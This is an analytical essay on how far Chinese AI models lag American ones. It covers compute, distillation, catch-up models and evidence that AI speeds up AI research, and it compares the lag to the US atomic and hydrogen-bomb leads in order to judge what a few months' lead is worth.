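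A more efficient training method lets followers reach old levels of performance (the access effect) and lets the leader reach new ones (the performance effect). If a method cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of ten, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute can build the leader's old model. But the leader can use the same method at full scale to build a model that the follower still lacks the compute to train. The follower closes the gap only if the leader's extra compute stops helping, because further improvement is either impossible or no longer useful.

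One can estimate how long a lag a shortage of compute should cause. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency with which a laboratory uses it. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and the follower has d times less of it, then:

lag in years = log d / log g

In Amodei's trend, the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, so g = 4 for a leader with fixed compute. If the leader also triples its compute each year, g = 12.

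| Follower's disadvantage | Lag if only efficiency improves | Lag if the leader also triples its compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times less | 20 months | 11 months |
| 3.5 times less | 11 months | 6 months |

The tripling is an assumption, and the formula ignores everything except effective compute. But it shows why a follower with far fewer chips can be only a short time behind. If the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold in a year, it was a tenth of its present level only 11 months ago.

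With Parrack's ratio of 3.5, the shortage of compute alone would put a leading Chinese laboratory about six months behind, which roughly matches most measurements. Distillation need not have given it any overall advantage, although it may have offset other weaknesses. Z.ai, however, has well under a tenth of Anthropic's compute. That implies a lag of at least 11 months, but its GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind in hacking. Distillation could explain why its compute went at least two or three times as far as the formula assumes, and so could better methods or chips missing from the spending figures.

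A threefold saving from distillation would be worth about five months at the faster rate of growth. American companies could hope to gain roughly that much time if they cut off access completely and followers found no substitute.

### Whether the lag grew when access tightened

American companies and officials have restricted access to the best models. By late February 2026 Anthropic had strengthened its checks on the types of account that distillers had used most. In April it released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and in June the government had Fable and Mythos withdrawn. If Chinese progress depended mainly on distillation, the lag should have begun to grow.

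It has not clearly done so. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose by one month between October 2025 and May 2026, far short of five, and the lag in the British hacking tests did not grow.

But the restrictions were not strict enough to make this a good experiment. The Next Web reports that, according to the September advisory, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, so at least one company apparently still had plenty of access after Anthropic's new checks. Companies also keep the answers they have collected, so models released in the summer could have used data from the previous year. Since Moonshot released K3's weights in July, other Chinese laboratories have also had a strong domestic model to distil.

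Other changes could have hidden an effect. Moonshot built a much larger model than before and did far more reinforcement learning. It says K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, its model of July 2025, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. It may also have gained access to better chips in Thailand. American models were also improving faster, so a steady lag in months could conceal a growing gap in ability. *On Kimi K3* makes this point when it puts K3 fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but calls those months "denser".

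Comparing Chinese companies with one another would reveal more about the importance of distillation than measuring China's overall lag. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax and Moonshot used Claude far more than DeepSeek did. If distillation mattered a great deal and Anthropic's restrictions worked, those two companies should fall behind relative to DeepSeek in models they began training after the restrictions. If all three kept up with the frontier equally well, either losing Claude's answers did them little harm or they had found other ways to get them.

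The November chip rule will test the other explanation. Companies with pending sales have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain the new licences. If a large training run takes about three months, the first Chinese models trained entirely under the rule could appear around mid-year. If the rule works and Chinese laboratories had relied heavily on rented American chips, those models should lag further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro does now, even if their developers can still distil as much as they like.

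## How the gap changes when the leader speeds up or stops

Restrictions on chips and distillation slow the follower down, but the leader's speed can change too. American laboratories would move faster if AI took over more of their research, and slower if the United States adopted some form of pacing. A simple model shows how each change would affect the gap, the lag and the catch-up time.

### A simple model of catching up

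In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that the technology people use improves faster the further it is behind the best technology known, and faster still where people are better educated. The model below adds the follower's own research to their idea. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe the United States and China.

Each month the leader's ability rises by v. The follower's ability rises by u through its own research, plus a fraction d of the gap G through diffusion. The gap therefore changes as follows:

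monthly change in G = v − u − dG

The follower picks up more from the leader when the gap is larger, so a small gap grows and a large one shrinks until it settles at (v − u)/d, where both sides advance at the same speed. Dividing this gap by the leader's speed, v, gives a lag of (1 − u/v)/d months.

Suppose the leader then stops. The follower starts at speed v but slows as it has less to copy, so its speed after t months is v·e^(−dt). When it catches up, it has nothing left to copy and moves at u, the speed of its own research. Setting v·e^(−dt) equal to u gives a catch-up time of ln(v/u)/d months.

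The table measures ability in points. It assumes that the leader at first gains one point a month and that the follower absorbs a tenth of the gap each month (d = 0.1).

| Situation | Gap (points) | Lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's own research is half as fast as the leader's | 5 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Follower's own research is a fifth as fast as the leader's | 8 | 8 | 16.1 |
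| Half as fast, then the leader doubles its speed | 15 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Half as fast, then both double their speed | 10 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Half as fast, then both double their speed and diffusion doubles too | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Cutting the speed of the follower's own research from half the leader's to a fifth adds three months to the lag but about nine months to the catch-up time, because the follower has only its own slow research to rely on once there is nothing left to copy.

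### What a faster leader gains

If the leader doubles its speed and the follower doesn't, the gap triples but the lag grows by only half, from 5 months to 7.5. A wider gap gives the follower more to copy, which partly makes up for its slower research.

This also keeps the lag below 1/d, or 10 months in this example, however fast the leader becomes. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In this model, a 12-month lead would require the follower to absorb less than about 8% of the gap each month, and a 24-month lead less than about 4%. Even an explosive speed-up at American laboratories could not produce such a lead unless they also leaked less. The limit would disappear if a follower that fell far behind could no longer absorb what it saw, perhaps because it lacked the chips.

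When the leader speeds up, the lag can fall at first, so the lag alone can wrongly suggest that the follower is catching up. When only the leader doubles its speed, the lag falls from 5 months to about 4.2 over the first four months, and takes seven months to get back to 5. By then the gap has doubled. The lag falls because the follower is still covering ground that the leader crossed at its old speed, and has more to copy while it does so.

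A follower that gets the same speed-up later can return to its old lag. If its research doubles in speed six months after the leader's does, the lag eventually returns to 5 months, although the gap in points is twice what it was. To keep a longer lead in months, the leader has to gain more from AI than the follower ever does, or keep finding new speed-ups before the follower matches the old ones.

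### Gan's model and growing compute

Gan treats diffusion in the same way, but lets the follower's own research accelerate. Its progress each month is

a · e^(γt) · φ(B)/φ(0) + δ(A − B)

A and B are the abilities of the leader and the follower, and t is time in months. The first term is the follower's own research, which starts from a speed a and grows with compute at the rate γ. The function φ measures how much a model of a given ability helps with research, and it rises tenfold as ability goes from 0 to 1 on Gan's scale. The second term is diffusion, where δ is about 0.106. At the start, the follower's ability grows by 0.0014 a month from its own research and 0.0062 from diffusion, so diffusion accounts for 81% of its initial progress.

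Growing compute shortens the catch-up time because it speeds up the follower's own research, the part of its progress that does not shrink as the gap closes. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year even without help from better models. Under these assumptions, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, compared with nearly 16 if the follower's own research stayed at its starting speed.

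The effect continues even if nobody improves a model. If both sides stopped development but kept installing chips, the gap in ability would stay the same. But a follower that resumed work after a year would need 8.6 months to close it, and one that resumed after two years would need 5.7 months.

The 12-month figure is an assumption, however. Gan took it and the six-month lag from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose a and δ to reproduce both. Gan's model therefore adds no support to that group's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up. The 81% depends on these assumptions too. In a version of the model with constant research speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months, and 58% if it is eight.

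Gan also considers followers that rely less on copying. All of them start six months behind and at the same speed, except the follower with as much compute as the leader. The table gives the speed of each follower's own research as the share of the leader's compute needed to produce it.

| Compute behind the follower's own research, as a share of the leader's | Progress from diffusion at the start | Catch-up time (months) |
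|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 |
| 50% | None | 6.0 |
| 100% | None | 4.4 |

The follower in Gan's main scenario does its own research as though it had 1.7% of the leader's compute, which looks low for China. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 would give a leading Chinese laboratory 29% of the leader's compute. If its researchers got as much out of each chip as American ones, the laboratory would catch a halted leader in roughly six to seven and a half months. The 12-month estimate would be right only if Chinese laboratories were much less productive than their compute suggests, perhaps because they depend on American laboratories for new ideas.

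The same assumption affects how much a leader can slow down and still stay ahead. The leader keeps its lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's main scenario, the leader could cut the share of its compute that goes to making models more capable from 50% to 0.86% without being overtaken. If it cut that share to 0.5% and spent a quarter of its compute on safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. With Parrack's ratio, the minimum share would be about 14%, close to the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose.

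Whether Washington should focus on chips or on leaks also depends on how strong the follower's own research is. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research speed or diffusion adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. If the catch-up time is only seven months, the cut in research speed still adds 0.6 months, but the cut in diffusion adds about 0.1. For a leader that plans to pause, controls on distillation are therefore most useful if China depends heavily on copying.

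### What would remain if America slowed down

The best-known lag figures all describe a race in which both sides are moving. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) prefer that a country considering pacing ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They have in mind a case in which the United States cannot reach a deal with China but American companies still pace one another.

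They divide the sources of Chinese ability into two groups. Homegrown capabilities come from China's own compute, talent and data. US-derived capabilities come from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning tasks, espionage, returning researchers, and the help Chinese researchers get from American models. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly contributes a lot and the United States could do something about it.

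The distinction is useful, but some capabilities derived from the US would outlast an American pause. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from how each source works, not part of the original argument.

| Source | Group | What would happen if American models stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips, researchers and data | Homegrown | They would keep contributing, and probably grow |
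| Smuggled chips | US-derived | They would keep working, and smugglers could bring in more |
| Purchased training tasks | US-derived | Companies could go on selling them |
| American models as research tools | US-derived | They would keep helping, at their present level |
| Distillation | US-derived | It would fade as Chinese models drew level |
| Espionage and returning researchers | US-derived | They would have fewer new secrets to pass on |

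In the simple model, smuggled chips count toward u, the follower's own research speed, even though they come from the United States. A US pause would therefore slow China less than its overall dependence on America suggests, unless the US government also enforced its chip controls.

In the model, how quickly the follower slows during a pause indicates how much time is left before it catches up. If the follower was five months behind when the leader halted, and its speed fell by a quarter over the next three months, d would be about 0.1 and the follower would catch up about seven months after the pause began. If its speed fell by 40% instead, that would imply it depended more on copying, and it would take just over 11 months to catch up. In practice, a laboratory releases too few models in three months for anyone to measure its speed this precisely, and it might hide its best one.

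A pause in practice would also be messier than a halt in a theoretical model. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on them fell by another 59% in a week. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, and the added computing there offset about 85% of the drop. A rule that stops work on a company's strongest models may leave it free to improve its other models with the same chips, and to restart the paused work quickly.

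### The evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The figures on the danger to OpenAI's own schedule come from its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which also describes how much of the company's research AI now does. In mid-August, agents worked 3.1 standard workdays for every day of human work in the research organisation, whereas before June they had worked less than people did. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Such spending has recently doubled about once a month, according to Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

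An agent that runs for three days may not do three days of useful research. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still chose the priorities, and high-level planning made up very little of what agents produced. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record, but researchers also had much more compute than in 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these figures do.

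Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, discussed such figures in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Denain thought the growth in spending was some evidence that researchers get a lot of value from agents. But it might partly reflect a switch from ChatGPT, which OpenAI's figures left out, to the company's coding tool, Codex. He did not see strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent, though he considered the possibility important enough to track.

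Lambert wondered how much of the growing alarm at the laboratories came from new evidence and how much from changes in their culture. Denain doubted that laboratory staff had seen anything specific that would justify far more alarm than the public evidence does. He suggested that a laboratory might get an early warning from its internal measurements, for example if its pre-training team began finding compute savings much faster than before.

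Other parts of research may also limit the gains from faster coding. Suppose a researcher spends half the day writing code and half choosing ideas and interpreting results. Even if AI made the coding instant, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects. Thomas Kwa of METR, which evaluates AI models, has analysed how much Anthropic's reported coding gains speed up research, though others at METR disagree with his conclusion. In the discussion of his analysis, one person reported that a team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

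METR has since tried to measure the results of the research directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks with access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

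The main evidence that Anthropic has sped up is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more to benchmarks.

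METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's speed rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without it the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

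This goes a good way towards answering Denain, because METR looked at how good the models were as well as how much their developers used them. But the evidence covers only one company and one year, and the tasks have clear answers. Readers also cannot check most of what METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, its rivals lack information that could speed up their work.

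The public might have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos rather than a lasting change of pace, and that the faster trend becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. He also cites writer Benjamin Todd's forecast that Claude could be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 if present trends continue.

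A lead compounds only if faster research produces models that speed up research again, so a single doubling of research speed is not enough. Anthropic may be near the point where this happens, since METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. But whether a faster laboratory lengthens the national lead also depends on what Chinese laboratories can do with AI.

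### Whether followers get the same speed-up

Chinese laboratories can automate their research with their own models, or with American ones if they get around the restrictions. Using American models would shorten the delay, but the laboratories would still have to wait for those models to be released.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief AI scientist, warned that the gap between China and the United States might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Zhipu competes with those companies and is short of compute, so he has reasons to stress the problem, but METR's assessment supports his point that unreleased models matter.

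Agents also need chips to run. A researcher who used $600 of computing a day, 250 days a year, would use $150,000 a year, about as much as Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek pays a typical junior researcher. Chinese models are much cheaper to run, so a follower could get a similar amount of work for less, though perhaps of lower quality. But testing the agents' ideas would also take compute. A Chinese laboratory with less than a third of its rival's chips would run out of capacity for experiments sooner, so it would probably gain less from the same agents.

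AI might help more with copying than with discovery. A follower's AI agents can read every new paper, reproduce results and search for a method that would explain a rival's test scores. In the simple model, this would raise d, and doubling d halves the lag. But Epoch AI notes that copying a rival's innovations or training on its models mainly helps a laboratory catch up. To overtake the leader, it has to develop algorithms and improve data faster than the leader.

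The available measurements cannot yet show how these effects balance out. Suppose the leader's speed doubled in October 2025 and the follower, whose research had been half as fast, did not speed up. In the simple model, a lag of 5 months would have grown to 6.3 by December 2026. If the leader's speed had instead risen by a factor of 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, the lag would be 5.7 months. Current estimates of the lag range from three months to about ten, so nobody could detect an increase of three weeks, or even six.

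The gap in points should have grown sooner. By mid-March 2026, five months into the same scenario, it would have grown by about 80% if the leader had doubled its speed, and by about 30% if the leader had moved at 1.4 times its old speed. Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models show growth of 14%, from 7 points in October to an average of 8 between January and May. Progress in the best American models on the market may therefore have sped up little by spring, or followers may have sped up too. The scores are imprecise enough that this is only weak evidence against compounding.

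### Forecasts of the lag

In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in Tom's Hardware in late November, Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The article attributes the pressure on Chinese laboratories to export controls, Chinese chips and software that are still maturing, and the crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be three times Raschka's current figure, but Chinese models were already about that far behind on private tests in spring, so a forecast like this is hard to check unless it specifies the test.

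In the simple model, a lag that started at 5 months would rise to 7.5 if the leader doubled its speed. It would reach the forecast's nine months if the share of the gap that the follower absorbs each month also fell by a sixth, which a partly successful crackdown on distillation might achieve. The forecast is therefore plausible if AI speeds up American research much more than Chinese research. If the follower's research doubled in speed too, the lag would be only six months, even with the same cut in absorption.

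The length of software tasks that models can handle doubles about every four months, according to scaling01. At that rate, a model six months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader can, and a model nine months behind can handle tasks about a fifth as long.

Finding out whether the lead compounds requires knowing how fast Chinese laboratories improve through their own research. Outsiders can use the laboratories' open-weight models and technical reports to estimate how much ability they get from a given amount of training compute. A series of figures like Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, checked by outsiders on private tests, would show whether Chinese research was speeding up.

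| Explanation | Gap in points | Lag in months | Efficiency of Chinese training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead compounds | Grows faster and faster | Grows | Improves at about its 2025 pace |
| Followers get the same speed-up later | Grows | Roughly steady | Improves faster, some months after American training does |
| AI has little effect on research speed | Roughly steady | Roughly steady | Improves at about its 2025 pace |

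Better efficiency could also come from distillation, so the testers would have to compare laboratories that used American models heavily with those that did not. The testers may also struggle to find hard enough tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

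The comparison should cover at least two new generations of models from each country, including the dates when they finished training. A lag that held steady for six months would not be conclusive, because in the simple model a follower can seem to keep up for that long even when the leader has doubled its speed. The case for compounding would be weak if the lag was still steady at the end of 2027, after American laboratories had sped up again, and Chinese training efficiency was improving faster than in 2025. The case would be strong if the lag had passed a year and was still growing while Chinese efficiency improved no faster than in 2025.

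## What a few months are worth against a rival that can retaliate

A lead of a few months gives Washington little time to use better models against China, and China's nuclear forces limit what it could do in that time. People who conclude that the lead buys little reason in four steps:

1. A lead is decisive only if the leader turns it into force, or into threats that the rival believes, before the lead ends.
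2. A rival whose nuclear forces would survive an attack can refuse demands on the matters it cares about most, and can punish any attempt to settle them by force.
3. The leader can therefore win only on lesser matters, where the rival would sooner give way than risk a nuclear war.
4. Most of these gains end when the rival has equally good models, unless the leader has used the time to get something it can keep.

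*The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay by Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, centres on the second step. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy illustrated this step with North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic strength, yet they have little ability to make it act against its will on issues it cares about.

James Fearon makes a similar argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Better AI would make a state stronger without making it care more about the prize.

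If this is right, there is less reason to race. In an essay also published by the Institute for Law & AI, Goldstein and Salib argue that the winner will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that the race is dangerous whoever wins if AGI threatens deterrence. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further and treat an all-out race for a lasting first-mover advantage as a security risk in itself. Their strategy, which aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, would have the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals develop.

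### The atomic monopoly

The closest precedent is the period when only the United States had atomic bombs. The United States tested its first on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months later. During that time the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the American advantage was greater than any that an AI lead could provide when both sides are vulnerable to nuclear attack.

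The United States had very few atomic bombs for most of this period: two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. According to David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), none of the bombs was assembled in mid-1948, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. Only about 30 bombers could carry them.

The Soviet Union could also retaliate. American military planners concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make Moscow surrender. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that Soviet forces could overrun Western Europe, except possibly Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia, according to an extract in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*. An American president who threatened Moscow with the bomb therefore had to consider that the Soviets might respond by invading Western Europe.

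The Berlin blockade was the clearest test. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city. President Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but these had not been modified to carry atomic weapons. Stalin kept up the blockade for almost eleven months, and lifted it after American and British aircraft had shown that they could supply the city through a winter. The bomb may have helped by discouraging him from shooting the supply planes down.

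| What Washington wanted | What happened | What the bomb contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Freely elected governments in Eastern Europe | Communists controlled most of the region by 1948 | Little or nothing |
| International control of atomic energy on American terms | Moscow refused | Little or nothing |
| Soviet withdrawal from northern Iran | Soviet troops left in May 1946 | Doubtful: Truman later spoke of an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one |
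| Western forces to remain in Berlin | They stayed | Perhaps protection for the airlift |
| No Soviet attack on Western Europe | None came | Unknown, because Stalin may never have planned one |

The American atomic monopoly seems to have been more useful for discouraging attacks than for changing what the Soviet Union was already doing. In 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy, came close to the same conclusion. It found that the country's mainly atomic forces could deliver a powerful blow but were not enough on their own to improve its position against the Soviet Union.

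Part of the explanation is restraint. Winter-Levy noted that American leaders didn't want to start another war or look like aggressors, and thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack. A more ruthless government might have demanded more, but it would have had only nine bombs to back its demands in 1946 and 13 in 1947.

Espionage shortened the US nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed the design of the Nagasaki bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet project one or two years. By that estimate, the monopoly would otherwise have lasted five or six years, so spying shortened it by between a fifth and a third. The Soviet Union was also short of uranium, which spies could not supply, just as distilling a leader's model does not provide a follower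 with chips.

The Americans also misjudged how long they had. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, their experts had not expected a Soviet bomb before 1952. When air samples revealed the test, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson at first preferred to believe that a laboratory accident had caused the explosion. A government that plans to use an AI lead until its last month could make the same mistake and have less time to correct it.

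If the US nuclear monopoly had lasted only three to eight months, like today's lag in AI, it would have ended by March 1946, when the United States had fewer than ten bombs. This comparison slightly understates the value of an AI lead, because each bomb required scarce plutonium or uranium, whereas a laboratory can copy a finished model as often as it likes. The United States won few concessions during its four-year monopoly, mainly because the bomb was a poor tool for getting them, but also because it had so few bombs.

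### The hydrogen bomb

The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter, and its length depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The United States exploded the first device with a modern two-stage design on 1 November 1952, but it weighed about 74 tonnes and no aircraft could carry it. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a simpler and much weaker bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion and could fit in an aircraft. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb until 22 November 1955.

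The lead was therefore nine months by one measure and three years by another. The Soviet Union dropped its two-stage bomb from an aircraft six months before the United States first did so in May 1956, although the United States already had hydrogen bombs that its aircraft could carry.

It is hard to find a large gain from this lead. The Korean War ended in July 1953, and President Eisenhower later partly credited nuclear threats. But Stalin's death that March had also removed an obstacle to peace, and historians still disagree about how much the threats mattered. In May 1954, two months after the largest American hydrogen bomb test, France lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu to Vietnamese forces that had no nuclear weapons.

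### An advantage about to vanish

Some officials wanted to use the American advantage before they lost it. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), an article on American strategy from 1949 to 1954, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that talk of preventive war was surprisingly widespread. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position to fight later.

The talk sometimes reached the public. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned his speech. A week later the Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. But attacking first went against a powerful American ideal, the historian Gian Gentile explains,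 so leaders who favoured it often spoke cryptically.

Neither Truman nor Eisenhower chose such a war. The National Security Council advised in 1950 that the country could fight only in response to aggression so clear that most Americans would support going to war, and recommended building up conventional forces to reduce dependence on atomic weapons. Eisenhower was less certain at first, writing to his secretary of state in September 1953 that an endless arms race might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his government had formally rejected the idea.

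Trachtenberg's main point is that the expected loss of the advantage affected policy even though no preventive war followed. In his account, American leaders were cautious in Korea in 1950 and 1951, when they thought their forces were too weak for a wider war. They were more willing to escalate by 1953, after a huge military build-up. *NSC 68* had called for that build-up, and according to *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze, who led its drafting in early 1950, thought war considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn.

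The American lead in nuclear weapons grew after the monopoly ended, and by 1955 the United States had about 2,400 to the Soviet Union's 200 or so. But the lead was becoming less useful, because a few dozen Soviet bombs on American cities would have been a catastrophe. Similarly, an American lead in AI could grow on every benchmark without giving Washington more power over Beijing.

### Whether nuclear threats win concessions

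Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann looked for a more general answer in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) by studying 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A state makes a compellent threat to get another state to change something, for example by giving up territory, whereas a deterrent threat is meant to keep the other state from acting. States with nuclear weapons got what they demanded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for states without them. After allowing for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more effective.

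Their explanation is that a coercer must be able either to take what it wants or to hurt its target without intolerable consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons are little use for capturing a disputed province intact. Using one over a minor dispute would also bring so much condemnation, and perhaps retaliation, that the target has good reason to doubt the threat.

Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in the same issue of the journal. He examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the state with more weapons got its way a little over half the time, while the state with fewer did so less than a fifth of the time. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had also found in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009) that nuclear states were more likely to prevail in crises against opponents without nuclear weapons.

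The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Kroenig counts a crisis as a success for a state that achieves its basic goals, which can mean only resisting the other side's demands, so the measure mixes deterrence with compellence. He also counts a crisis more than once if it involves several states.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures have a selection problem. A weak state may give way before a nuclear power has to threaten it, and that success never enters the data. Nuclear powers may also make harder demands. The lower success rate therefore doesn't show that nuclear weapons made threats less effective, although the data do count against the idea that they make coercion easy.

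Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, criticise Kroenig on historical grounds. They re-examine the Cuban missile crisis and three later crises that people often cite as proof that superiority works, and argue that the usual accounts leave out concessions by the stronger side. In 1962 the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, yet President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. They also object to treating crises as interchangeable data points when so much depended on particular leaders. That objection applies to Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistics too.

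Some strategists think a partial advantage could still give a state leverage. As Winter-Levy explained, the damage-limitation school sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20, so a state that could destroy most of its rival's weapons might make more credible threats. The United States had this kind of advantage for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. An AI lead might offer something similar, but a president would have to risk at least two cities on an estimate of how many of the rival's weapons would survive.

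AI could be a better tool of coercion than nuclear weapons in both ways that Sechser and Fuhrmann consider important. Drones can help seize territory without destroying it, and a cyberattack has much milder consequences for the attacker than a nuclear strike. The record of nuclear threats is therefore poor evidence about small demands that a leader in AI backs with limited force. It is better evidence about large demands, because a rival that can retaliate can turn any serious conflict into a nuclear one.

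### From a better model to a better armed force

Below the nuclear threshold, a better model is useful only after an armed force has started using it. In June 2025 the US Government Accountability Office reported that major American weapons programmes are now expected to take almost 12 years from their start to deliver even a first version. By comparison, Chinese models are three to eight months behind American ones.

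It would be a mistake to conclude that slow adoption cancels the lead. If both armed forces take two years to adopt a model, the side that had it six months earlier also fields it six months earlier. The difference between their adoption times is what matters:

fielded lead = lag between models + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

The table uses invented adoption times and a lag of six months.

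| Leader's adoption time (months) | Follower's adoption time (months) | Leader's fielded lead (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 6 |
| 24 | 18 | 0 |
| 36 | 24 | −6 |
| 12 | 24 | 18 |

A modest difference in bureaucratic speed can therefore wipe out the lead in models or triple it. Cutting a year from the Pentagon's testing and purchasing would add more to the lead in fielded systems than most measures to slow Chinese laboratories.

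Armed forces also replace their equipment gradually. If a force needed five years to re-equip completely at a steady pace and had a six-month lead, a tenth of its units would have the new system when the rival's first units received theirs. That might win a local battle, but it would not transform the balance between two large armed forces.

Software can be deployed faster. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, and was using the first programs in the Middle East by December. Learning to use such tools well took longer. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its targeting methods through a series of exercises that began in 2020. Eventually, about 20 people could do work that had occupied more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

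Fearon attributes such delays to the thousands of small decisions needed to turn an idea into a working force, many of which set one part of an organisation against another. He suspects that AGI's most important military benefits will go to whoever uses it to make their defence industry far more efficient. That depends at least as much on government and society as on the model, and three extra months with a better model would not determine who succeeds.

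### Why weapons are harder to copy than models

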